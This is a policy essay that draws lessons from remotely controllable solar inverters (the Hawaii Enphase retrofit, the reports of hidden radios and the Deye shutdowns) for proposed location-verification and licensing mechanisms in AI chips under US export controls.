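# What Remotely Controllable Energy Equipment Teaches about Governance Features in AI Chips

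## How remote control works in inverters and in AI chips

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the electricity grid. Most inverters also connect to the internet, which lets a manufacturer, an installer or a power company read their data, update their software and change how much power they deliver. Since 2024, governments have had to decide whom to trust with this remote access. The decision is awkward because much of the equipment comes from China.

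A similar question now arises for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The United States restricts their export, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed features that would let a chip prove where it is, or stop it from working without a valid licence. These features have hardly any operating history, but grid companies have worked with remotely controlled inverters for more than a decade. Their experience is the nearest thing to evidence about what happens when outsiders can remotely control equipment they don't own.

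### From the cloud to the rooftop

Solar panels produce current that flows in one direction, while the grid needs current that reverses direction many times a second. An inverter converts one to the other by using transistors to switch the direction of its input very fast, and filters then smooth the result into a clean wave, according to the US Department of Energy's introductory guide *Solar Integration*. A large solar farm may run all its panels through one central inverter. A house may have a single inverter for a row of panels, or a small "microinverter" on each panel.

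Inverters also help to keep the grid steady. The heavy spinning turbines in older power stations resist sudden changes in frequency. Inverters have no spinning mass, so engineers program them to stay connected through a brief dip in voltage or frequency (to "ride through" it), to disconnect if the disturbance is large or lasts too long, and to adjust their output when the frequency drifts. The inverter's firmware, the stored software that runs its hardware, controls these responses.

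The consultancy DNV described the usual route of a remote command in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report for SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's association. Suppose a virtual power plant, a company that pools thousands of rooftop systems, wants one house to deliver less power at noon. Its computers send the request to the inverter maker's cloud service through an interface that the maker provides. If the maker has authorized the company to control the device, the cloud service sends the instruction over the internet to the home router, or over the mobile network to a SIM card. The inverter's firmware then replaces the old power limit with the new one and changes how the transistors switch, which lowers the output. The inverter sends a stream of measurements, called telemetry, back to the maker's cloud, where the company can see whether the command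 worked.

A remote command can affect an inverter without directly setting its power output. Under the European standard EN 50549, an inverter typically operates between 85 and 110 percent of the grid's nominal voltage and between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz, and must disconnect outside those limits (for voltage, only after an extended period). The limits are settings that someone can change on site or remotely. Changing them has no visible effect while the grid is stable, but it alters how the inverter will respond to the next disturbance.

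Several parties have access to inverters. According to SolarPower Europe, makers typically need the most, since they install firmware, change configurations and troubleshoot. Installers need to read data and change settings, owners often only read data, and smart-home services often get full access to the plant. In plants above about 1,000 kilowatts, operators run their own control systems, and the maker usually has no direct access once the plant is in service, although it still supplies firmware updates. Small rooftop systems are therefore more open to remote access, and they also have the least professional oversight.

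DNV based its risk assessment on a deliberate worst case, in which anyone with remote access to a system could do anything to it, from starting and stopping it to replacing its software. DNV acknowledges that many brands restrict access, but no regulation required them to, and DNV's inspectors often found installations without such controls.

Remote access to inverters exists because visiting rooftops is slow and expensive. The US solar trade association SEIA (2026) lists patch management, the routine repair of software flaws, among its uses but warns that companies must manage the access properly. Grid companies also want this access, as an episode in Hawaii in early 2015 showed.

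By then, about 51,000 Hawaiian customers, or 12 percent of all residential customers, had rooftop solar, and more than 60 percent of their systems used microinverters from the American company Enphase. Older standards required solar systems to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. This was becoming dangerous on an island grid with so much solar power, because a fallen tree or a lightning strike could switch off much of the supply just when the grid most needed it. Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric worked out more tolerant ride-through settings, and Enphase sent them to about 800,000 microinverters.

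The upgrade took one day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*. Enphase's cloud systems were already in contact with each microinverter every five minutes through a data link over the power line, so the upgrade only required new parameters. Together the devices could deliver up to 140 megawatts, or about 175 watts each. IEEE Spectrum places all of them on Oahu, but Enphase and Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii's Shaky Grid?* give the 800,000 figure for Hawaii as a whole, which fits the customer numbers better.

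Enphase estimated the savings at tens of millions of dollars. It gave no breakdown, but the alternative would have been to send technicians to about 30,000 properties. The same channel could also destabilize a grid in one day, and the equipment would work the same way. The important point in Hawaii was that the utility had helped choose the settings.

### Accelerators and export controls

An AI accelerator is a chip that carries out many of an AI model's calculations at once, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Developers connect these chips in clusters with very fast links, and by 2025 the largest developers typically used more than 100,000 chips to train a model. Much of the research on governing chips uses Nvidia's H100 as its example.

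The H100 already contains much of what remote governance would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, a start-up check of the maker's signature on the firmware, and attestation, in which the chip issues a signed statement about itself that others can verify. Counters on the chip track operations, memory traffic and power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, points out that chips already transmit temperature and power telemetry.

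AI accelerators, like inverters, have firmware, telemetry and a network connection. But a household inverter usually connects directly to its maker's cloud, whereas the operator of a data centre controls what passes between its chips and the outside world. Some AI developers would like to cut the outside connection altogether for security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released its first rule on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm publication, describes the aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the computing power for frontier AI models, which have military as well as civilian uses.

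The policy has changed more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China with case-by-case review.

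The US tightened its export controls again on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned and qualifies for an exclusion. They also need one to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that customers could otherwise use chips over the internet that nobody may ship to them. The rule calls this "remote access", but "remote rental" is clearer, because running programs on somebody else's chip does not give the customer control over its firmware or its licence.

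All these rules share a weakness, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the government can reliably tell who holds it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Because officials cannot tell harmless buyers from front companies, they end up restricting both.

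### What a mechanism in a chip could do

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are the proposed remedy. In 2024 CNAS defined them as secure components, in AI chips or related hardware, that assist with AI governance policies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines them more broadly, as functionality embedded in the hardware used to develop and run AI systems, including network cards and switches. Under this definition, some mechanisms might need only a change to firmware or drivers, not new hardware. A mechanism delivered as a firmware update could reach chips already in use, much as Enphase's settings reached microinverters already on roofs.

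CNAS gave three examples: location checks, limits on fast connections between chips, and licences. O'Gara and colleagues add a fourth category, reports on the work a chip performs. Sorting the proposals by the power each would give someone outside the data centre is more useful for judging remote control. Ansari's feasibility ratings show how far along each proposal is.

| Power over the chip | Example | Ansari's rating |
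|---|---|---|
| Learn its identity or location | Signed, timed replies to servers in known places | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires research |
| Learn about its workloads | Signed counts of the computation performed | Requires research |
| Limit its use | A cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed | Speculative for limits in the chip itself |
| Disable it | A licence that runs out, or off-switches in the circuitry | Requires research; remote disablement is also politically speculative |

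Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A 10-millisecond round trip means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows the area. This can show that a chip is outside China without revealing which building it is in.

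Workload reports would also rely on signatures. Meters in the chip would count clock cycles or another measure of activity, and the chip would sign the totals so that a regulator could check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss more ambitious versions, in which a developer proves, without handing over the model, that it ran a certain safety test or left out certain data.

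A limit on use differs because it constrains the owner. One design fixes a set of chips that may communicate at high speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside the set. Another gives each chip an adjustable cap on how many other chips it can connect to. The chips would check the cap periodically and restrict their own connections if an authorised body had lowered it.

Offline licensing, the most far-reaching mechanism, requires the chip to have a signed digital licence for a certain amount of computation. A meter deducts the computation used, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another licence. The chip can verify a licence with only the issuer's public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter. Parts of this scheme have commercial precedents. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy licences to unlock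 certain functions of a chip.

The categories in the literature do not match these powers exactly, so readers can infer little from a mechanism's name about how much control it hands over. "Cluster configuration" in O'Gara and colleagues' scheme covers both reporting which chips are connected and limiting their connections. Location verification on its own is a form of reporting, but O'Gara and colleagues mention combining it with "geolocking", which would stop accelerators from working in prohibited places.

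### Four questions for both kinds of equipment

Four questions help compare a rooftop inverter with an AI chip in a data centre: whether the remote channel is disclosed, whether it can carry commands or only reports, who holds authority over it, and what the device does when the connection fails.

Disclosure comes first because owners cannot monitor or block a channel they do not know about. Most inverter connections are openly known, and the owner may well use the same cloud service through a phone app. The alarm of May 2025, however, arose because security experts reported finding undocumented cellular radios in inverters and batteries, as Just Security's *Securing Solar* recounts.

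An inverter's communication channel normally carries commands, because that is much of its purpose, but a chip feature that only checks location gives nobody the means to stop the chip. However, whoever can install new firmware may be able to turn a reporting feature into a controlling one, so whether anyone can control the chip remotely depends on the update process as well as on the feature that the maker advertises.

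The maker of a household inverter holds most of the authority over it and decides what everyone else may do through the cloud. In a licensing scheme for chips, authority would rest with whoever can sign licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, likewise locates governance authority in the signing key. CNAS gives two older examples of hardware-enabled mechanisms whose effects depended on who held control. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones, protects the customer by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip contained a back door that let officials read private data.

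As for lost connections, an inverter can make power without the internet. SolarPower Europe assumed that 70 percent of small European systems were online and thought the true share was above 90 percent, partly because some makers limit the warranty on systems that are not. The rest still generate. (Losing the grid is another matter: in a power cut an ordinary inverter has to disconnect.)

A chip with a location check would also keep computing while disconnected, but the regulator would learn nothing about where it was. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location if its measurements fail to rule that out. A chip with an offline licence keeps working through an outage until its allowance runs out. *Resourced Authority* separates issuing a licence, which is slow and happens online, from enforcing it, which is fast and happens locally, and insists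 that the chip should never need to reach the authority at the moment of use. A smaller allowance gives the issuer tighter control but leaves the operator less time to fix the connection.

The plainest difference between the two cases is that the chip features would be public and required by law, while the fear about inverters concerns access that is hidden or held by a foreign company. The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chips have been illegally diverted. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and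 periodic on-site audits would count. The quoted requirement is thus about reporting, and Commerce could satisfy it without a remote channel.

The bill is not yet law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it among three chip bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the committee's chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

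A public act of Congress would disclose an American power to disable chips, but for a data centre in Malaysia that power would still be foreign-held access. Ansari expects many states to find such a power unacceptable, and regards this political objection, more than any technical one, as the main obstacle to remote disablement.

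## Undocumented communication devices: what was found and what was not shown

Most of the public concern about undisclosed channels goes back to one Reuters story, published on 14 May 2025. It said that US experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to check for security problems had found "rogue" communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. The product documents did not list the devices.

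The Reuters story, which the South African news site TechCentral republished, relied on two people who were not named because they had no permission to speak to the press. Only one of them said that over the previous nine months undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The story mentions cellular radios only in connection with the batteries, but later accounts, including Just Security's, place them in inverters as well.

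Power companies usually put a firewall between their inverters and the internet so that the equipment cannot communicate directly with China. A cellular radio could bypass the firewall through its own mobile connection. The two sources thought the consequences could be catastrophic, and one spoke of a built-in way to physically destroy the grid.

The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Without those numbers, "some" could mean two units of one model or a pattern across the industry. The story gave no technical description of the devices and no example of anyone using one. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries.

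The Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the reported devices. It told Reuters that there were significant challenges with how manufacturers disclosed and documented their products' functions. A spokesman said that "this functionality" might not have malicious intent, but that buyers needed to understand fully what their products could do. The department was trying to close the gaps through contract terms and software bills of materials, which list a program's components. The wording suggests that officials knew of something, though most of the answer is about documentation in general. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing" China's achievements in infrastructure but did not address the devices.

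Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) and asked for more details and credible named sources. The trade publication pv magazine said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the information.

By 20 May, ThaiCERT's *Suspicious Devices Found in Chinese-Made Inverters* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team, had dropped the caution, calling the components "kill switches" and treating their presence as confirmed, with no new evidence. Trade associations drew conclusions that suited their members. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) quotes the head of SEIA, who saw the reports as another reason for Congress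 to keep the tax credits that bring inverter production to the United States. The European Solar Manufacturing Council wanted the European Commission to investigate the potential for sabotage and espionage. Neither group claimed to have information beyond what Reuters had published.

### Later warnings and the 2026 inspection

A week after the Reuters story, the Danish energy trade association Green Power Denmark told the newspaper Berlingske that inspections of imported electronics had found parts with no obvious reason to be there, according to DK Havenergi's *Electronics for the Danish energy sector contained mysterious parts* (2025). The parts were on printed circuit boards for energy supply equipment. Jørgen Christensen, the association's technical director, told Reuters that the association did not know how critical the find was or whether anyone had bad intentions. The boards came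 from a development project that had never been connected to the grid.

Unlike the American story, this case has a named organisation and a named spokesman behind it. But it does little to corroborate that story, because Green Power Denmark told pv magazine that the boards had nothing to do with solar inverters. SolarPower Europe also acknowledged this, but still cited the find to pv magazine as a reason for stricter European rules on solar equipment.

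In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration sent out a four-page note about "undocumented cellular radios" in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems, the electronics that monitor and control rechargeable batteries. Such equipment powers road signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. The note advised highway authorities to make an inventory of their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals and disable or remove any undocumented radios.

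The May story may have been one of the sources for the note that appeared to confirm it. When Reuters asked about the note's basis, the Department of Transportation replied that it "summarises public and unclassified reporting" (*US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure*, 2025). The note also cited federal and state reporting and "national-level assessments", but outsiders cannot check those. The US cybersecurity agency CISA referred Reuters to the Department of Transportation, which referred further questions back to CISA.

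Uri Sadot, who runs the solar security firm SolarDefend, complained to pv magazine that the highway note still did not make clear which equipment was suspect or whether anyone had found anything. He wanted a public, well-documented teardown of an inverter that contained illicit communication devices, and considered the burden of proof unmet without one.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (29 January 2026) went further than the highway note, describing news reports of unexplained devices as "corroborated" by a Department of Energy report. Its footnotes cite the May 2025 Reuters story for the news reports and a November 2024 study of grid batteries for the corroboration.

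That study, Idaho National Laboratory's 91-page *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), does not report finding any hidden radios. The laboratory traced supply chains, largely from open and commercial sources, and ranked components by the harm that their misuse could cause. The study criticizes poor documentation and warns that malicious code could open a back door or send out signals, but this does not corroborate the claim that hidden radios were found. The study also predates that claim. The Department of Energy's *New CESER Report Offers Supply Chain Mitigation Strategies for Battery Storage Systems* (2025) announced it in January 2025, four months before the first Reuters story.

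The railroad alert was also badly timed. In response to the media reports, the Department of Energy had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters, and its analysis is dated 20 January 2026, nine days before the alert. The department shared the analysis with parts of the energy industry but did not release it publicly. The public knows about its contents through pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) and the reporting of Nichola Groom at Reuters. Both pv magazine and Groom had access to the document.

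In two of the inverters, the communications differed from the official documentation. The department judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional". Overall, it found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in the inverters it examined.

This is the best evidence so far. It makes the May 2025 Reuters story more believable because experts found undocumented communications in about one of every fifteen inverters they opened, but also less believable because they did not conclude in either case that anyone had meant harm. It is unknown whether these two inverters have any connection with those in the story.

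Thirty inverters is a small sample. Idaho National Laboratory counted more than 1,500 inverter models from 96 manufacturers on California's list of approved equipment alone. Neither press account explains how the laboratories chose their units. Even if they chose at random and would have recognised any malicious device, finding none in 30 would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above roughly one in ten. Both accounts describe an inspection of inverters, and the most specific claim in the Reuters story, about cellular radios in batteries, has had no public test.

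### Unused, unlisted or covert

Inspectors can establish that a communication device is undocumented by comparing the equipment with its manual, but to call the device malicious, they need to know what someone intended it for. The presence of a modem does not establish intent, because a modem can be used for remote maintenance as well as sabotage. The same problem arose in March 2024, when a US House committee drew attention to cellular modems on port cranes that outsiders could access remotely.

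The most innocent explanation is that the manufacturer uses one circuit board for several products. Idaho National Laboratory notes that inverters for different kinds of plant often contain similar or identical components, with different functions enabled on the same hardware. A commenter on Schneier's blog made the same point about radios, saying that a common chip for several kinds of wireless link saves on inventory and development. If a product doesn't use the modem, its manual may not mention it. A Department of Energy analysis reported by pv magazine supports this explanation, since it found that documentation often covers only active communications features.

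Alternatively, the radio may work, and the maker may use it for maintenance but not have documented it properly. Battery makers routinely collect data from systems in the field to catch early signs of failure or fire. Idaho National Laboratory says the interfaces they use are poorly documented in most installations. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, warns that inverters may communicate with manufacturers or third parties in ways users cannot see. Relabelling adds to the problem, because the company whose name is on the box may not have designed what is inside.

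The remaining possibility is that someone wanted a way around the owner's firewall. The case for this rests mostly on motive and opportunity. Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, told Reuters that China sees value in being able to disrupt parts of American infrastructure. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with its intelligence agencies. These are good reasons to inspect the equipment, but they apply to every Chinese inverter, so they cannot show that a particular radio is malicious. The IEA estimates that China had around 80 percent of the world's capacity for manufacturing solar and battery inverters in 2025.

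A proper teardown could do much to separate the three explanations, because each predicts something different about the device.

| Evidence | Unused part of a shared board | Unlisted maintenance link | Deliberate covert access |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the radio | May lack an antenna, SIM card or power | Complete and working | Complete, but perhaps dormant |
| Traffic | None | Regular reports to the maker's usual servers | Unexplained destinations, or none yet |
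| Firmware | No code that uses the radio | Ordinary monitoring code | Code that conceals the link or ignores the owner's settings |
| Other products | Same board, with the radio listed in some manuals | Same link across the maker's range | Perhaps only in units for certain customers |

Traffic should be the easiest of these to check. Another commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that a cellular radio in the United States must use an American mobile network, so someone could find out whether it was connecting, even if not to whom. The Reuters story mentions no such records. Finding no traffic would prove less, because neither an unused modem nor a dormant back door produces any. Investigators would then have to examine the firmware.

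Many companies that could inspect this equipment have agreed by contract not to. Idaho National Laboratory describes supply contracts that bar integrators, the firms that assemble complete battery systems, from inspecting or reverse engineering the components they buy, even those sourced through American companies.

Even a thorough teardown might not reveal why a maintenance link is undocumented. The link gives the maker the same access whether an engineer forgot to list it or a manager decided not to, so in practice the owner needs to know what it can do.

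### What a hidden radio would add

Sadot's other objection is harder to answer. He told pv magazine that manufacturers do not need rogue devices to control large amounts of solar power, because they already service home and small commercial inverters over the internet. A week before the Reuters story, a leading European inverter manufacturer had told PV Tech that inverter companies could switch off the grid if they wanted to. The manufacturer compared the risk to Russia's restriction of gas supplies after the invasion of Ukraine, which almost nobody had expected.

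Idaho National Laboratory calls this kind of access "legitimate persistence". It lists direct connections to offshore sites for managing firmware among the common problems with Chinese power electronics. As an example of an ordinary arrangement, it cites the Chinese company Sungrow, which supplied components for the Chisholm Grid, a large battery project in Fort Worth, Texas, and now maintains the facility under a long-term service agreement. Such agreements can require a connection, so the maker has no need to hide one.

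Owners cannot always cut these connections, because investigators have often required battery makers to hand over the safety data collected over them. The laboratory expects that the safety benefit may outweigh the security risk in such cases.

A hidden radio would therefore add the most where the manufacturer has the least documented access, as in large plants. There it could restore access the operator believes it has blocked, and it would keep working after a government had banned ordinary remote connections. It would add very little in a house whose equipment already reports to the manufacturer's cloud service. The effect on the grid would also depend on how many devices could be reached. According to pv magazine, the Department of Energy thought that undocumented communications in a single inverter were unlikely to affect the whole grid, whereas coordinated manipulation at many sites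 could have larger effects but would be harder to carry out.

Most of the official advice would make sense even if nobody had ever reported a hidden radio, because it reduces the risk from documented and undocumented channels alike. The Federal Railroad Administration tells railroads to treat inverters as networked systems instead of passive appliances, separate them from other networks, switch off unused services and watch for unusual connections. The Department of Energy recommends checking which communication protocols a device uses and disabling any that aren't needed. It also suggests detailed firmware analysis and hiring American companies for operation and maintenance. The agencies could give this advice without settling the factual dispute.

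### From hidden radios to hidden chip functions

The campaign against Chinese energy equipment began before the Reuters story. US senators had introduced a bill against certain Chinese batteries in February 2025, and earlier in May the European Solar Manufacturing Council had called for limits on remote access. The story led to the inspection, appeared in the railroad alert, and gave supporters of later supplier bans a vivid example.

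Secrecy made the episode worse, whether or not the devices were malicious. Nobody had told owners which makers and models to look for, so they could not remove the devices if they were a threat. Manufacturers also had no specific accusation to answer if the devices were harmless. The inspection might have calmed the dispute, but the department did not publish it, and a week later another federal agency was still describing the original claim as corroborated.

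A similar accusation about an AI chip would be harder to prove or refute. An expert can see a radio after opening the equipment's case, but a function inside a chip's circuitry or firmware is less visible. Nvidia faced this problem in 2025, when China alleged that the company's H20 chip contained back doors.

Chips also commonly contain unused functions, such as those that Intel On Demand unlocks for a fee. If a chip maker documented only the features that were switched on, as inverter makers often do, a customer who discovered an extra function could not tell whether it was a leftover from another product or a means of control. Even if the function proved harmless, the customer would have reason to wonder what else the maker had left out.

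A law such as the Chip Security Act would make one function public, the check for illegal diversion. Foreign buyers would still want to know what else in the chip could communicate or accept commands. The inverter dispute suggests that chip makers should disclose all such functions, including those that are present but disabled, before anyone makes an accusation.

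## Switching equipment off: the Deye inverters and proposed chip licences

In November 2024, six months before Reuters reported on hidden radios, inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Ningbo Deye Technology stopped working in homes in the United States and elsewhere. The opinion newsletter Public blamed cellular radios that Deye had supposedly built into them, but no other account of the shutdown mentions such radios. The inverters could connect to the internet in the ordinary way, and nobody has shown that Deye needed anything more to shut them down.

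Deye denies controlling the inverters remotely. It says the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, which makes the episode a rough precedent for AI chips that need a licence to run.

### What happened in November 2024

Deye sells inverters under its own name and also makes them for Sol-Ark, an American supplier of solar and battery equipment. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German IT blog BornCity, reports that Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States since 2018. Other dealers sold Deye-branded inverters there anyway. Traders call these "grey market" goods, meaning genuine products that the seller has no right to sell in that country.

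On 15 November some of these inverters displayed a message and stopped producing power. Public quotes it as "This inverter is not allowed use at Pakistan/USA/UK", followed by a request to return the inverter to the supplier. The message also gave a contact for each of the three countries.

A house with a grid connection can usually manage without its solar inverter, but an off-grid house may lose everything that runs on electricity. The most detailed description of what the shutdown meant for a customer is an unverified comment under the BornCity post. The commenter, a German with a property in Costa Rica, reported 16 days without power, water, a toilet or a warm meal, until Deye supplied a code. One Deye employee had replied that they were on a business trip. The owner then found different firmware on the inverter and needed Deye's help again to get the newest version.

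Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions. It complained that the message wrongly suggested that Sol-Ark could provide service or a warranty for these inverters. Until 31 December, it offered the affected households an equivalent inverter at a reduced price, so they could restore their power by buying a second one.

Two competitors that develop inverters together, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek, saw an opportunity and issued a joint announcement on 19 November. They called inverters the property of the customers who buy them and promised never to use "unauthorized software or codes" to disable hardware "sold through our channels" (EG4 Electronics, 2024). Dealers had sold the Deye inverters outside the official channels, so EG4 could disable grey-market inverters in the same way without breaking this promise.

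### A command or an automatic check

Deye gave its account to the German technology site heise online, which published it in *Photovoltaics*. Three people familiar with the matter gave Reuters an account that disagrees with Deye's on almost every point. Reuters published its story in May 2025, and thinc.blog reprinted it in *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025). Deye did not respond to Reuters.

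| Account | What stopped the inverters | Where, and how many | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deye, to heise online | An automatic authorisation check, without remote control | "A few", all in the United States | No US safety certification |
| Sol-Ark | Deye's actions | Deye-branded inverters in the United States and Puerto Rico; no number | Unauthorised sales |
| Three people who spoke to Reuters | Someone disabled them from China | The United States "and elsewhere"; number unknown | None given, but a commercial dispute followed |
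| Owners' reports, collected by BornCity | Deye, over the internet | Also Canada, Panama and Costa Rica; no number | Sol-Ark's exclusive rights |

Deye's denial depends on what counts as remote control. To check its authorisation, an inverter must compare something about itself, such as its serial number, with a list or a rule. Deye did not say where that list is. If it is on Deye's servers, the company could stop an inverter by changing an entry, without sending a command. Deye could then truthfully call the shutdown automatic, though it would affect the owner in the same way as a remote command.

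Inverters in different countries stopped within days of each other, which suggests that something changed centrally. BornCity also understood from Sol-Ark's statement that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. A check that relied only on information already inside the inverter would have stopped those too. This evidence does not show whether Deye changed a list, sent a command or installed new firmware.

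Deye also worded its statement carefully. The company said there was no evidence that anyone had "maliciously" controlled the inverters through its cloud services, which does not rule out control for a commercial purpose. It mentioned only a pop-up message and did not say whether the same mechanism cut the power.

The reason for the shutdown is also in dispute. Deye said that its contracts bar distributors from selling inverters in the United States without UL certification, an American safety mark, and that the check protects people from unsafe equipment. But an American safety mark cannot explain why the message named Pakistan and the United Kingdom. EG4 said that some messages referred to exclusivity agreements, so a commercial motive fits better. Both explanations could still be true, because Deye had little reason to certify models that it had no right to sell in America.

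Deye's claim that the problem was confined to the United States conflicts with owners' reports from at least three other countries. BornCity's headline also names Pakistan and the United Kingdom, but the evidence for those two is weaker. It consists of the wording of the message, and BornCity cites no owner in either country whose inverter stopped.

The main official account is *Power Surge* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. It concludes that Deye meant to enforce an exclusive distribution agreement, not to commit sabotage. It leaves open whether Deye disabled the inverters remotely or a built-in check shut them down. Its notes cite Reuters, heise online and a post on a solar forum, so the report adds official weight but no new evidence.

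The commission still treats the case as a national security warning, with some justification. Whichever account is right, Deye's equipment stopped supplying power to homes for reasons other than a fault. A company that can do this to protect a sales territory could also do it for another reason, or because a government told it to.

### Buyers who did nothing wrong

The owners had not signed the agreement between Deye and Sol-Ark, and many had probably never heard of it. Some may not have known their inverters were grey-market products. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, on an electricians' forum, an Ohio solar installer posting as solarken passed on reports from owners who believed they had bought Sol-Ark inverters from American distributors. The installer worried that such units might come off the same production line, with the same branding and packaging, and be hard to tell from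 genuine ones.

These reports are second-hand, and Sol-Ark says that none of the inverters carried its brand. A solar blogger whose work BornCity had relied on also sent BornCity a correction, saying that the shutdown had not affected Sol-Ark inverters and that nothing indicated Deye could shut them down. The confusion is understandable, since one company makes the equipment for both brands.

Another problem, which a BornCity reader noticed, was that the agreement concerned where dealers could sell the inverters, but the message concerned where people could use them. A rule about use also applies to people who buy an inverter second-hand or move house with it. The reports from Canada and Panama suggest that the check was also inaccurate, because the message did not name either country.

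In Germany, Deye had a better reason to intervene. Some of its microinverters for balcony solar panels lacked a safety relay that German grid rules require. The federal network regulator thought owners should disconnect the devices for the time being. Deye passed this on to its customers and promised a free retrofit, an external box containing the relay. It then released firmware that made the inverters depend on the box.

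Some owners did not want the box, so they set their routers to block the addresses of Deye's update servers. A later update came from different addresses and installed itself anyway, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*. Systems without the box stopped feeding in power. Owners got them running again by fitting the box, although some had to wait until the next day.

These owners had refused a free repair that the safety rules required, so they have a weaker complaint than the grey-market buyers. But the update overrode a decision they had made about their own equipment, and they learned of the update when the power stopped. The manufacturer can still reach a device by another route after its owner blocks a few addresses.

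Remote control can also stop equipment by accident. The forum post *Deye COMM Error After Firmware Update* (April 2026) describes how Deye pushed an update that left the owner's inverter with a persistent communication error. Switching everything off and on again did not help, but a second remote update did. Deye could undo its mistake only because it could still reach the inverter, and a chip that has stopped for lack of a licence would also need some way to receive a new licence.

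### How a licence would work in a chip

If offline inverters did keep running, a check like Deye's would not stop chip smugglers, who could keep their chips off the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal cannot be reliably sent to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. He therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving.

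The licence cycle has six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it cannot do its normal work.
2. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once, and its owner sends the number to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
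5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, so the owner must obtain another licence before it runs out.
6. If no valid licence arrives in time, the allowance reaches zero and the chip stops until one does.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips that each needed 2,000 licences a day for five years would use 3.65 trillion licences, but a 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. The chance that a new number matches any old one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. The signature prevents forgery, and because the chip holds only the public key, taking it apart would not reveal how to sign a licence.

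The authority only has to stop signing licences to refuse permission, so a refusal has the same effect on the chip as a broken connection.

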